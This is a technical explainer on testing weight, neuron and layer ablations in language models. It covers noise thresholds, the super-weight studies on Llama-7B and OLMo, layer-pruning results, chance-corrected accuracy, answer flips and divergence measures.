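*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) suggests three small edits for rewording a prompt: a typing error, extra line breaks, and synonyms for some verbs and adjectives. It treats a complete rewrite as a new test, which seems right because a rewrite can make a question easier or harder.

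These variations are only for measuring the spread. In the main comparison, the intact and ablated models should get the same prompts, engine, hardware and settings. If the tester trains the model further after the ablation, they must repeat that training too. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project in which changing only the training seed moved scores about twice as much as the usual error bar for a 1,000-question test would suggest.

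Three runs per condition are common, but they give a poor estimate of the spread. If scores follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation is about 0.5 to 6 times the measured value with three runs, and about 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten. Ten is a sensible minimum for a small test, where each run takes little compute. *DecoyCount* (2026), a study of how models count objects in images, compensates for having only three runs by pooling the variation from 18 combinations of model and condition.

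The same study gives a simple rule for reading a difference between two single runs. Where σ is the standard deviation between repeated runs, the difference has to exceed

1.96 × √2 × σ

When two scores differ only because of noise, the difference falls below a threshold of 1.96 × √2 × the standard deviation about 95% of the time. The √2 is there because both scores vary. If repeated runs of an intact model have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the threshold is 3.3 points. A 2-point drop in a single run of the ablated model could therefore easily be noise, but a 9-point drop is very unlikely to be.

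The rule assumes that both models are equally noisy, but an ablation might change the noise. In *DecoyCount* the standard deviation ranged from 0.19 points for GPT-6 Astra in one condition to 2.47 for Kimi K3 in another. Repeating the ablated model's runs too is safer. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a method that needs fewer runs. Researchers ran the unmodified systems three times and most of the modified ones once, then repeated a few modified ones to check that their noise was similar.

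Answer flips need the same comparison. If changing the number format flips 19 answers in 100, and an ablation also flips 19, the number of flips does not distinguish the ablation from the format change. The direction of the flips is more informative. If 17 of the 19 go from right to wrong and 2 go from wrong to right, the ablated model's score has fallen by 15 points, whereas the format change in Du and colleagues' test moved the score by one point.

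These repeats do not show how the result would differ on other questions. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) reports standard deviations below 0.5 points for one model's scores across three seeds, but warns against treating this as the uncertainty of the scores, because every run used the same questions. The choice of questions usually matters more than the variation between runs, and a later section works through the statistics.

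### Measuring on fixed text

A tester can avoid the cascade by giving both models the same finished text, instead of having them generate their own, and comparing the probabilities they assign to each next token. If the models' most likely tokens differ at one position, the next position is unaffected, because both models still get the original text as input.

Khan and Kumar compared five ways of running the same intact model. The leading token flipped at only 7 to 9 positions in every 1,000. If flips occurred independently, even 7 per 1,000 would give a 125-token answer a 58% chance of containing at least one, and one is enough to change the rest of the answer. They measured this rate on maths problems, where one of the five methods changed 41% of generated answers, so the flips probably cluster in some texts. A rare flip can therefore make two nearly identical models look very different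 when they generate text, whereas on fixed text it affects only its own position.

A tester can also use probabilities to measure the size of a change. They can calculate the difference in loss, or the KL divergence, between the intact and ablated models, then compare it with the same figure for the intact model run at two batch sizes.

Yavuz used a similar method to study groups of 12 neurons, measuring the difference between the logits of the right answer and a tempting wrong one, such as "Scar" and "Simba". Every batch included a baseline run with no intervention. For the two-step questions, Yavuz also repeated 30 measurements per question with a different batch size and without reusing stored results from earlier tokens. The largest discrepancies were between 0.125 and 0.5 logits, depending on the model. When testing whether two neurons affected each other's influence, Yavuz counted only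 effects at least three times as large as this noise and at least 5% of the whole group's effect.

Testing on fixed text cannot reveal every kind of damage. A model that tends to repeat itself may still predict a well-written paragraph by someone else, because the paragraph keeps introducing new content. To find out whether an ablation causes loops like the one in the blog experiment, testers have to let both the intact and the ablated model write, then compare any increase in loops with the number that appear or disappear when they rerun the intact model with another seed or batch size.

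## Deleting one weight, with 7,000 others as the control

emre570's hunch was that a language model depends on its largest numbers. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, tested a version of it on Llama-7B, an open model from Meta with about 7 billion weights. They deleted one weight and measured the damage on seven tests and two collections of text. They also deleted 7,000 other large weights while keeping that one, and measured the damage again.

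### One weight and the activation it creates

Yu and colleagues use the term "super weight" for one of a handful of weights whose deletion destroys a model's ability to write text. They list between one and six super weights for each of nine models.

All of them are in the same kind of matrix, the down projection, which is the last step of an MLP. It turns the activations of the MLP's neurons into the vector that the MLP adds to the running sum. Each weight in the matrix connects one neuron to one position in that vector:

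output at position j = sum over all neurons k of (activation of neuron k × weight from k to j)

Normally many modest products contribute to this sum. But suppose one neuron has an activation of 200 and a weight of 3. Their product is 600, so the other products hardly matter if they are mostly below 1 and partly cancel. Llama-7B's super weight works like this. It connects neuron 7003 in layer 2 to position 3968, where it produces an enormous value that Yu and colleagues call the super activation. This value usually appears at the first token of a text. It stays at the same position and the same size through the rest of the model because later layers only add to the running sum. Deleting the super weight shrinks the super activation by 75%.

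The super weight is easy to find because the super activation is so large. Yu and colleagues run the model once, on any prompt, and record the largest input and the largest output of each layer's down projection. In Llama-7B, both peak in layer 2. The input peak identifies the neuron and the output peak identifies the position, which together pick out one weight. They set that weight to zero and repeat the search until the large peaks are gone.

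One prompt is enough for this search because the peaks hardly depend on the prompt. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) checked this in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* by running 1,000 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, through OLMo-1B, a small open model. The same nine weights produced the largest peaks for every passage. But a large peak only makes a weight a candidate super weight. Yu and colleagues list just two super weights for OLMo-1B, so the model may well still work without most of the nine.

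Without its super weight, Llama-7B assigns more probability to very common words and punctuation. Averaged over 500 prompts, "the" became roughly twice as likely, a full stop about five times as likely and a comma about ten times as likely.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the super activation explains all the damage by deleting the super weight but restoring the super activation by hand. Average accuracy rose from 35% to about 50%, which they describe as recovering 42% of the loss. That figure may be too high. On two of the seven tests, the restored model's score matches the intact model's to two decimal places, while on another it scores 12.79% against the intact model's 73.51%. A copying error seems more likely than two perfect recoveries. Across the other five tests, the recovery is about 31%. By either figure, most of the damage remains, so the super weight must also act in some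 other way.

### What the 7,000 weights rule out

These are the main results for Llama-7B:

| Weights deleted | Average accuracy | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| The super weight | 35.14% | 1,211 |
| The 7,000 other largest weights | 69.22% | 6.08 |

In the last row, deleting 7,000 other weights, some of them larger than the super weight, lowered accuracy by less than one point. Without this control, Yu and colleagues could not have ruled out two other explanations for the first two rows: that language models are fragile and deleting any weight might have this effect, or that deleting any very large weight would.

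Deleting the super weight raised the average loss per token by 5.36, or ln(1,211/5.67). Deleting the 7,000 others raised it by 0.07, about 1/77 as much.

The control deletion did a little harm. It lowered the score on LAMBADA, a test of whether the model can supply the last word of a passage, from 73.5% to 69.9%. None of the other six scores fell by as much as a point.

A matched control would equal the ablated component in number, type and size. The 7,000 weights differ in number, but this makes the test harder to pass, since deleting 7,000 weights had far more opportunity to do damage than deleting one. They are a fair match in size. Type is the weakest part of the match, because Yu and colleagues do not report how many of the 7,000 were in down projections or in layer 2.

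So the control doesn't show whether other weights in the same place matter just as much. Two more sets of deletions would help to settle this. One would remove other single weights that feed position 3968, to test whether the model depends on everything that goes there. The other would remove other weights attached to neuron 7003, to test whether the model depends on everything that comes from it. Both sets should include weights about as large as the super weight, if there are any.

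Subramanian and colleagues used a similar control to test whether training only the super weights could improve a model. When they trained 4,096 weights in OLMo-1B that they had targeted as super weights, its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 61% to 26%, which is close to guessing. When they instead trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in down projections, accuracy rose to 64%. Both sets contained the same number and type of weights, so neither factor can explain the drop. They ran the control with only one seed, but the 38-point gap is much larger than the variation between seeds in their other experiments.

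Yu and colleagues also print a before-and-after example in which the intact Llama-7B completes a prompt sensibly and the ablated model writes gibberish. Alone, this pair would be open to the same objections as the blog's two answers about Python. It doesn't show how often the ablated model writes gibberish, and it includes no text from the model that lost 7,000 weights. The table fills both gaps, so the argument doesn't depend on the gibberish, which just illustrates what a perplexity of 1,211 looks like.

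### Correcting for lucky guesses

Accuracy fell "to guessing" according to the paper's abstract, but effectively to zero according to its introduction. The average was 35.14%, and which description is closer depends on the chance level.

On a test with two options, a fall from 80% to 60% removes two thirds of what the model could lose, although it looks like a quarter. The correction is to subtract the chance level from both scores:

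share remaining = (ablated score − chance) / (original score − chance)

For the super weight deletion in Llama-7B, this gives:

| Test | Task | Chance | Intact | Ablated | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | choose how to do an everyday task | 50% | 78.67% | 59.90% | 35% |
| WinoGrande | decide which noun a sentence refers to | 50% | 70.01% | 56.12% | 31% |
| ARC-Easy | easier science questions | 25% | 75.29% | 39.60% | 29% |
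| SciQ | science questions | 25% | 94.60% | 39.40% | 21% |
| HellaSwag | choose how a text continues | 25% | 56.93% | 30.68% | 18% |
| LAMBADA | supply the last word | about 0% | 73.51% | 0.52% | under 1% |
| ARC-Challenge | harder science questions | 25% | 41.81% | 19.80% | none |

Guessing would score about 28.6% on average, so roughly 16% of the above-chance performance remains. Saying that accuracy falls "to guessing" is therefore a slight exaggeration, and saying that it falls "to zero" is true only of LAMBADA.

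On ARC-Challenge, the ablated model did worse than guessing. This can happen because the test includes only questions that simple word-matching programs got wrong, so a damaged model that relies on word associations will tend to pick a wrong option.

The correction becomes unreliable when the intact model scores close to chance. The smallest Gemma 3 base model scores only 4 points above guessing on ARC-Challenge, so a one-point change, which could easily be noise, would move the share remaining by 25 percentage points. An easier test is a better choice for such a model.

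### Why the scores differ so much

After the same deletion in the same model, about a third of the above-chance performance remained on PIQA and almost none on LAMBADA, probably because the two tests have different formats.

Yu and colleagues give the example "Summer is hot. Winter is". The intact model continues with "cold", at a probability of 81.4%. The ablated model's most probable token is "the", at only 9.0%. If the ablated model gave "cold" 2% and "loud" 0.01% (both figures are invented), it would fail a test that asks for the next word, because "the" comes first. It would still pass a test that offers a choice between "cold" and "loud", because the program compares only those two.

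LAMBADA is the first kind of test. The model must give the right word a higher probability than every other token in the vocabulary, including the common words that the deletion makes more likely. The other six tests are multiple choice, so a model can pass them as long as it still ranks the options correctly.

Subramanian and colleagues repeated the deletions in five models, using the positions Yu and colleagues published, and found a more extreme case. The last column shows the ARC-Easy scores corrected for chance.

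| Model | Weights deleted | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | ARC-Easy | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% | 6% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% | 73% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% | under 1% |

OLMo-7B's perplexity rose about 4,400-fold, but it kept nearly three quarters of its above-chance performance on ARC-Easy. This is possible because the program picks the option with the lowest perplexity. If a deletion divided the probability of every token in every option by 4,400, each option's perplexity would rise 4,400-fold and their order would stay the same. The real damage was less uniform, since accuracy fell by 13 points, but much of it must have affected right and wrong options alike.

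Subramanian and colleagues also suggest that OLMo-7B held up better than OLMo-1B because it is larger. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B are at least as large and fell almost exactly to chance. The deletion may also have been incomplete, because Yu and colleagues list four super weights for OLMo-7B and the replication removed two.

Phi-3-mini ended with a perplexity less than a tenth of OLMo-7B's and a far lower score on ARC-Easy. OLMo-7B would therefore seem the more damaged of the two if judged only by perplexity, but the less damaged if judged only by ARC-Easy. Testing whether an ablated model can still write requires having it write, or at least find the right word without a list of options.

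### Large weights that made no difference

Subramanian and colleagues tried a simpler way of choosing weights in five further models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, by deleting the two largest weights in each model's down projections. Perplexity changed by less than 0.2%, and no accuracy score moved by more than half a point. Qwen's largest weights were about 1.20, well above the 0.83 of OLMo-1B, which had collapsed after losing two weights.

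This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers did not use both methods of choosing weights in any one model. Size may be a poor guide to super weights, or these five models may not have any. To tell which, Subramanian and colleagues would have had to delete the two largest ordinary weights in OLMo-1B as well, and search the five other models for activation peaks. A search by size is not enough to support their claim that the effect does not extend to all language models.

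The 7,000-weight control doesn't have this problem, because both deletions were in Llama-7B. Together, the two studies support the claim that, in several models, a few particular weights that create a very large activation are necessary for writing coherent text. They rule out the broader claim that a language model depends on large weights just because they are large.

emre570's threshold of 5.0 would probably have missed such weights altogether, because every weight in OLMo-1B's down projections, including both super weights, is much smaller than that. Nor do the results single out creativity, as the blog did. Deleting Llama-7B's super weight lowered all seven scores, on tests that range from science to the use of pronouns.

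### A repair, and a guess about lobsters

*Superweight Damage Repair in OLMo-1B utilizing a Single Row*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an overnight experiment on a laptop. The post combines careful measurement with a guess based on a few examples.

The experimenter deleted one of OLMo-1B's two super weights and measured loss, perplexity and KL divergence on a slice of WikiText-2. Perplexity rose from 17.4 to 2,884. To repair the model, the experimenter froze all of it and trained only a patch to bring its probabilities closer to the intact model's. The patch was a list of numbers added to the row of the down projection that had contained the deleted weight. After 400 training steps, perplexity was down to 25.2. The deletion had raised loss by 5.11 per token, and the repaired model's loss was still 0.37 higher than the intact model's, so the patch had undone about 93% of that increase.

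The patch had a cosine similarity of only 0.13 to the original row, so it did not simply restore the old weight. A similarity of 1 means two lists of numbers point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. The repair got much worse when the experimenter kept only the patch's 16 largest entries, so it must have relied on many small changes.

This result helps to separate the parts a model needs in order to work from the parts that store its knowledge. The ablated model continued "Paris is in France. Tokyo is in" with "the ocean", and the patch corrected this. The patch is one row of numbers trained on 2% of WikiText-2's training text, so it is unlikely to have restored the model's knowledge of geography. More likely, that knowledge was still in the frozen weights and the ablation stopped the model from using it. The Tokyo prompt is a single example, but the recovery in loss supports the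 same reading. The evidence would be stronger if the experimenter had also tested text from outside Wikipedia, because the training and test text both came from there.

The post concludes that the deletion had hit a "water neuron", but this is a guess. Looking at individual tokens, the experimenter noticed marine biology terms such as "lobster" and "North Sea". The ablated model had also repeated "mar" many times after placing Tokyo in the ocean.

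The lobsters may come from the text used for measurement rather than from the weight. WikiText-2 is divided into training, validation and test portions. An example in the documentation of GluonNLP, a software library, shows that the validation portion opens with "Homarus gammarus", the scientific name of the European lobster. In a copy of the article on Hugging Face, the second sentence compares it with the American lobster. The validation portion has only 60 articles, according to Language Model Playground's *lmp.dset._wiki_text_2*, so a small slice from the beginning could be largely about lobsters. The post does not specify which portion it used, but if it was this one, marine terms would appear among the affected tokens whatever the weight did.

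We cannot tell from the text why the model wrote about the ocean when asked about Tokyo, but that was one prompt. The post's other example, "The capital of Canada is", produced "a lot of people" and then "leaves of of of of".

A proper test would use several hundred passages about the sea and several hundred about other subjects, chosen so that the intact model predicts both groups equally well. If the weight specifically serves marine topics, deleting it should raise the loss much more on the passages about the sea. A second test would count the marine words in the answers that the intact model and the model without the weight give to several hundred prompts unrelated to the sea. OLMo-1B's other super weight would make a good control, because it feeds the same position in the vector from a different neuron. If deleting that one produces just as many marine words, there is no reason to link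 the sea to the first weight.

### A handful of neurons, and how well the controls match

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, a 2025 paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, Qin, Lyu and colleagues looked for equally critical neurons in 21 models. They use "neuron" broadly, to mean any single number in a component's output, and count more than 1.1 billion neurons in a model with 72 billion weights.

Their search has two stages. They add random noise to the input 100 times and rank the neurons by how much their activations change. Then they set the top neurons to zero, adding one more each time, until the perplexity of a 30-token text rises tenfold. Neurons chosen this way are certain to raise perplexity on that text, so the useful evidence is their effect on other texts. On WikiText-103, a larger collection of Wikipedia articles, zeroing three neurons in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct raised perplexity from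 10.2 to about 22,400. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was the hardest to break, needing 45 neurons zeroed to raise its perplexity from 7.4 to 101.

Perplexity rose most in Gemma-7B, from 9.98 to about 6 × 10²¹. Uniform guessing among Gemma's 256,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 256,000, so the ablated model must assign almost all its probability to wrong tokens. Above that level, a higher perplexity mostly reflects more confidence in wrong predictions, so this result does not mean that Gemma-7B lost far more ability than the other models.

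Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct also collapsed, from 12.4 to 401, after losing 11 neurons. It is one of the five models that Subramanian and colleagues had found unharmed by the loss of their two largest weights, so the search by size had missed its weak spot.

Qin and colleagues also report that three models with at least 70 billion weights scored exactly zero on seven tests after the ablation. One of the tests, GPQA Diamond, has four options per question, so guessing would earn 25%. A score of zero suggests that the scoring rule contributed to the result. The models had to write their answers out, and the scoring program failed any response it classed as incoherent. The ablated models wrote strings of backslashes or jumbled characters, which contain no answer to mark. The zeros therefore show that the models could no longer write an answer, but this test could not show whether they could still have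 ranked the four options, as OLMo-7B could.

As controls, Qin and colleagues zeroed up to 1,000 random neurons in the same three large models and averaged the results of 10 random selections. They also zeroed the neurons with the largest activations and those with the largest gradients (a measure of how strongly a small change in a neuron affects the loss). Zeroing any of these groups did far less damage than zeroing the handful of critical neurons.

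These are useful controls, but the paper does not describe the random neurons as matched to the critical ones. The critical neurons were mostly in down projections, in the first and last few layers. If Qin and colleagues drew the random neurons from the whole model, most of them would have been elsewhere. In that case, the comparison shows that the critical neurons matter more than typical ones, but not that they matter more than their neighbours. For a matched control, the researchers would zero three other neurons from the same down projections, with activations as similar in size as possible, and repeat this with many different selections. The control that zeroed the neurons with the largest activations partly addresses this, since it shows that a large activation is not enough by itself to make a neuron critical. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, which reports a similar collapse, identifies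 its "keystone neurons" by their strong activation across many different tasks.

Another experiment by Qin and colleagues may help explain why such neurons matter. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, they multiplied the activations of the seven critical neurons by various factors. Halving the activations raised perplexity only from 5.5 to 6.1, reversing their sign raised it to 26, and setting them to zero raised it to 3.9 million. If the exact values carried information, reversing them should have been at least as harmful as removing them. The result fits better with Qiu's proposal about outliers and normalisation, because reversing a number's sign does not change the size by which normalisation divides the vector.

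As Qin and colleagues zeroed more of the critical neurons, perplexity stayed close to normal, then shot up once they had zeroed the whole set. Zeroing any one neuron alone had little effect, so a tester who restored each neuron before zeroing the next could have concluded that the model needed none of them.

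## Removing whole layers: what the choice of tests reveals and hides

Llama-7B could no longer write coherent text after losing one weight, yet some models can lose dozens of whole layers and still score well on certain tests. Engineers call removing layers "layer pruning" and use it to make models smaller and faster. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025) removed up to about half of the 80 layers in Llama-2-70B before its accuracy on two question-answering tests collapsed. The pruned models did almost as well as the original on those two tests, but much worse on a test of school maths.

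### Choosing the layers

Every layer adds its output to the running sum, so a block of layers that barely changes the sum looks dispensable. Gromov and colleagues measured the change by the angle between the vector that enters a block, x, and the vector that leaves it, y:

d = (1/π) × arccos( x·y / (|x| |y|) )

The distance d is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles. Gromov and colleagues calculated d at the last token of many texts and removed the block with the smallest average. The vector that had entered the block then went straight to the layer after the block. The smallest distances were mostly among the deeper layers, although the last layer usually changed the vector a great deal.

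They then trained the pruned models briefly on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text, a step they call healing. A healed model doesn't show the effect of removing layers alone, because the training also changes how the remaining layers behave. But Gromov and colleagues also report results without healing, and healing made only a modest difference to question answering.

The two tests were MMLU, a large set of four-option questions on many subjects, and BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. As the researchers removed more layers, accuracy on MMLU stayed near its original level, then fell abruptly to the 25% expected from guessing. The drop came once they had removed 45% to 55% of the layers in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in the Qwen models.

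In the healed models, by contrast, the loss on ordinary web text rose slowly and steadily from the first layers removed, and it kept rising at the same rate where MMLU accuracy collapsed. Both measures were needed, because the early damage showed only in the loss and the collapse only in MMLU accuracy.

### The same kind of pruning on other tests

Gromov and colleagues also tested the pruned Llama-2-70B on GSM8K, the school maths problems, and on HellaSwag, in which a model chooses how a text continues. Both scores began to fall as soon as any layers were missing.

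In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from several smaller models, then trained the pruned models on answers written by the intact ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached about 90% of its original score on multiple-choice tests, but only 63.4% on tests that required it to write its answers. These ratios aren't corrected for guessing, so lucky guesses inflate the multiple-choice figure.

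The damage was severe on GSM8K, where guessing earns almost nothing. Pruning cut Llama's score from 79.3% to 0.9% and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's from 89.4% to 2.1%. Even after further training on GSM8K's practice problems, the two models reached only 51.5% and 65.2%.

Shrestha and colleagues also removed one layer at a time, without retraining. Maths and programming scores dropped sharply when certain layers were removed, and those layers differed from model to model. News summaries mostly stayed about as good. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports that removing one or two layers can be enough to break long chains of reasoning.

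### Why choosing can survive when writing fails

As the super weight results showed, a model that can no longer write may still pass a multiple-choice test if it ranks the right option first. On MMLU, the options it ranks are often just the letters A to D.

To solve a GSM8K problem, a model must write out several steps and end with a number that the program can find. Suppose a solution has eight steps, and an ablation lowers the chance of getting each step right from 98% to 90%. If errors are independent and any error makes the final answer wrong, the share of correct solutions falls from 85% to 43%. That is a loss of 42 percentage points, compared with 8 on a test of single steps.

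This also helps explain why Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) reached such an optimistic conclusion in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They deleted single layers, or swapped neighbouring ones, in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic, but after changes to other layers the models typically kept 72% to 95% of the intact models' next-token predictions. That is impressive for one token, but even with 95% agreement, a 50-token answer would have only an 8% chance of containing no changed prediction, if changes were independent. Many of the changes would be harmless differences in wording, but a single wrong digit would make a calculation wrong.

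Answer length can't be the whole explanation, however. Gromov and colleagues ran a version of MMLU in which the model had to write out its reasoning before answering, and the pruned Llama-2-70B held up about as well as on ordinary MMLU. Its score on HellaSwag fell as soon as layers were removed, even though HellaSwag is multiple choice. They suggest that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for storing knowledge. The comparison between the two versions of MMLU is less clear than it looks, because the intact model scored only about 43% on the written version, against 69% on the ordinary one, so its score could fall only 18 points before reaching the level of guessing, rather than 44.

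Shrestha and colleagues distinguished between the two explanations more directly by giving models 200 small sums, such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", and checking whether the right digit was the most probable next token. The models didn't have to write out any working. Removing single layers near the middle of Llama still lowered accuracy substantially, and after models lost a quarter of their layers, average accuracy across three model families was 29%. Guessing among ten digits would give about 10%. So pruning had damaged the arithmetic itself, not just the ability to write a long solution. In one written answer, a pruned model wrongly calculated 32 × 6 as 364.

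How fluent the text seemed was a poor guide to this damage. Removing any one of several layers in Qwen and Llama ruined maths scores but left the writing fluent. In Mistral, removing layer 24 made the output repetitive without a matching drop in scores, because the model gave a valid answer before it started repeating itself. A tester looking for strange output, as in the blog experiment, would have flagged the Mistral ablation and missed the harmful ones in Qwen and Llama.

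### Six capabilities in four small models

To compare capabilities fairly, researchers need to test all of them in the same pruned models. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues, 2026) did this with four families of small instruction-tuned models. The researchers removed 2 of 16 layers from Llama-3.2-1B and from OLMo-2-1B, 4 of 24 from SmolLM2-1.7B, and 7 of 28 from Qwen2.5-1.5B, choosing layers whose output closely resembled their input.

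Each test had between 150 and 300 items, and every version of a model got the same ones:

- structured output: 150 requests for data in JSON, a format that other programs can read;
- function calling: requests that the model must turn into a call to the right tool with the right arguments;
- instruction following: 300 prompts with rules that a program can check;
- maths: 200 GSM8K problems;
- safety: 100 unsafe prompts that the model should refuse and 100 harmless ones that it should answer;
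- knowledge: 300 MMLU questions, scored by the probabilities of the answer letters.

The table shows how much of each score remained after pruning, before any retraining. The safety and knowledge figures are corrected for guessing, as described in the previous section. On the other four tests, guessing would score about zero.

| Capability | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | SmolLM2-1.7B | OLMo-2-1B |
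|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 0% | 0% | 5% | 4% |
| Maths | 7% | 0% | 6% | 2% |
| Structured output | 6% | 4% | 21% | 49% |
| Knowledge | −5% | 24% | 68% | 9% |
| Safety | 39% | 37% | 29% | 64% |
| Instruction following | 43% | 20% | 33% | 66% |

The rows are ordered from the most to the least damaged capability, by average rank. Function calling and maths collapsed in all four families, but the order of the rest varied. Dhoka and colleagues put the uncertainty of each figure at roughly 10 points either way, so small differences mean little.

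Without the correction for guessing, knowledge and safety would have seemed the least affected capabilities, keeping 57% to 87% of their scores. The four rankings would also have seemed to agree more closely. Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no agreement, was 0.92 with the raw scores and 0.62 with the corrected ones.

A model so broken that it wrote only gibberish would still get a safety score of 50%. The score averages the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered, and the program recognises a refusal by stock phrases near the start of the response. Gibberish would contain no such phrases, so the program would count every prompt as answered, giving the model 0% on the unsafe prompts and 100% on the harmless ones.

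Healing helped some capabilities far more than others. With a million tokens of training, divided equally among six kinds of data, function calling returned to between 54% and 97% of the intact model's score, and instruction following to between 58% and 71%. Maths reached only 15% to 38%, or 29% to 58% with 4.48 million tokens. A later section discusses whether such recovery means that the capability was still there in hidden form.

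Llama's score on structured output was 149% of the original after the shorter training. The intact model had succeeded on only 32% of those prompts, so the training probably taught it a format it had never handled well. Dhoka and colleagues rightly don't count the excess as recovery. They would have had to give the intact model the same training to find out how much of the remaining improvement was repair and how much was new learning. The training material was also similar to the tests, so recovery on other tasks may be weaker.

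For each capability, Dhoka and colleagues set aside 60 items, separate from the test items, to decide how to divide the training data and which parts of the model to train. They took the reported scores from the test items alone. If they had used the same items for planning and testing, they would have tended to pick plans that happened to suit those questions.

They also report where the separation failed. They added one version of their planning method after seeing test results for Llama and SmolLM2, so OLMo was the only family whose test results had not influenced that version's design. Test results that led researchers to change a method are no longer a fully independent check on it, even if no test items entered the training data.

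### Unchanged accuracy, changed answers

A steady MMLU score can also hide changes in individual answers. For this reason, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, brought answer flips into tests of compressed language models. Most of their experiments used quantisation, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits. Accuracy typically changed by no more than 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong.

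Dutta and colleagues then repeated the layer pruning of Gromov and colleagues on Llama-2-13B. As they removed more of the last layers, MMLU accuracy changed only modestly, but the number of flips rose almost linearly.

Gains nearly balance losses, even though a four-option question has three wrong answers, because the model's wrong answers are easier to change than its right ones. On MMLU questions, Llama-2-70B's top option led the second by an average of 0.76 in probability when the model answered correctly, but by only 0.43 when it answered incorrectly. Under one form of 4-bit quantisation, 5.0% of its right answers changed, compared with 13.2% of its wrong ones.

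Suppose an intact model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, and an ablation changes 5% of its right answers and 15% of its wrong ones:

- 30 right answers become wrong;
- 60 wrong answers change, of which 30 become right and 30 move to another wrong option.

Accuracy is still exactly 60%, but 60 answers have flipped and 90 have changed in all. (Dutta and colleagues leave changes from one wrong answer to another out of the count.)

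Suppose 100 of the questions need a calculation, and the intact model got 60 of those right. If 25 of the 30 losses are on these questions and the 30 gains are spread evenly over the whole test, only 3 of the gains are on calculations. Accuracy on calculations then falls from 60% to 38%, while accuracy on the other 900 questions rises from 60% to 62.4%. The overall score stays at 60%, so it doesn't show the large loss in calculation ability.

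Something similar happened in Dhoka and colleagues' safety test. The intact Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones, for a balanced score of 73%. One of the pruned and healed versions refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones, for a score of 72%. The averages are almost equal, but the second model complied far more often with both kinds of prompt.

But a high flip count does not prove damage, because an intact model's answers can also flip when only its number format changes. Dutta and colleagues found that 12% to 30% of answers on GSM8K flipped after quantisation, and part of that could be this kind of variation.

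Dutta and colleagues used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations that GPT-4 marked out of ten, to try to show that flips matter to users. Llama-2-70B scored 7.43 when intact and between 6.80 and 7.23 in its six quantised versions. These six falls are not independent evidence of damage, because all are measured against the same intact score, which one lucky marking could have raised. In the same experiment, a quantised Llama-2-13B scored 0.35 higher than the intact one, which they attribute to noise in GPT-4's marking. Noise of that size could account for several of the falls. They also compared ten sets of answers by eye, chosen from about 30 that had similar problems, and admit that this part is subjective.

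### Measuring how far a model has moved

Perplexity has the same weakness as accuracy, because improvements on some tokens can cancel losses on others. Suppose a model gives each of two tokens in a text a probability of 0.4, and after an ablation gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The product is 0.16 both times, so perplexity stays at 2.5 although both predictions changed a lot. KL divergence would detect this, because it compares the original and ablated models token by token and is never negative, so changes can't cancel.

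But we can't tell from a KL divergence of, say, 0.1 how many answers have changed. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, studied this in 802 altered copies of 19 models, including copies with missing layers. Each copy processed the same fixed texts as its intact original. Felicio counted a flip whenever the most probable next token changed, whether or not either token was right, so these flips differ from those of Dutta and colleagues.

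Within one model and one collection of text, the flip rate grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. A small shift in the logits changes the gap between the two leading tokens in proportion to the size of the shift, while KL divergence grows with its square. When KL divergence quadruples, the flip rate therefore roughly doubles. But across different models and texts, flip rates at the same KL divergence could differ by a factor of up to about four.

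Total variation was easier to interpret. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. For the Colosseum prompt in the first section, it is

½ × (|0.665 − 0.212| + |0.245 − 0.576| + |0.090 − 0.212|) ≈ 0.45

Averaged over a text, total variation was close to the flip rate, with a typical ratio of 1.05. If the average is 0.04, about 4 in every 100 top tokens have probably changed. The rule was less reliable on program code, where two of the models Felicio tested later fell outside the expected range.

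Like KL divergence, total variation does not show whether a model has got worse, and Felicio warns that a model closer to the original is not always more accurate on tasks.

### A model that chose the wrong name

Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, found a case in which perplexity ranked two damaged models in the wrong order. They pruned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, by removing attention heads or MLP neurons instead of whole layers. They chose 30%, 50% or 70% of these components, at random or by the size of their weights.

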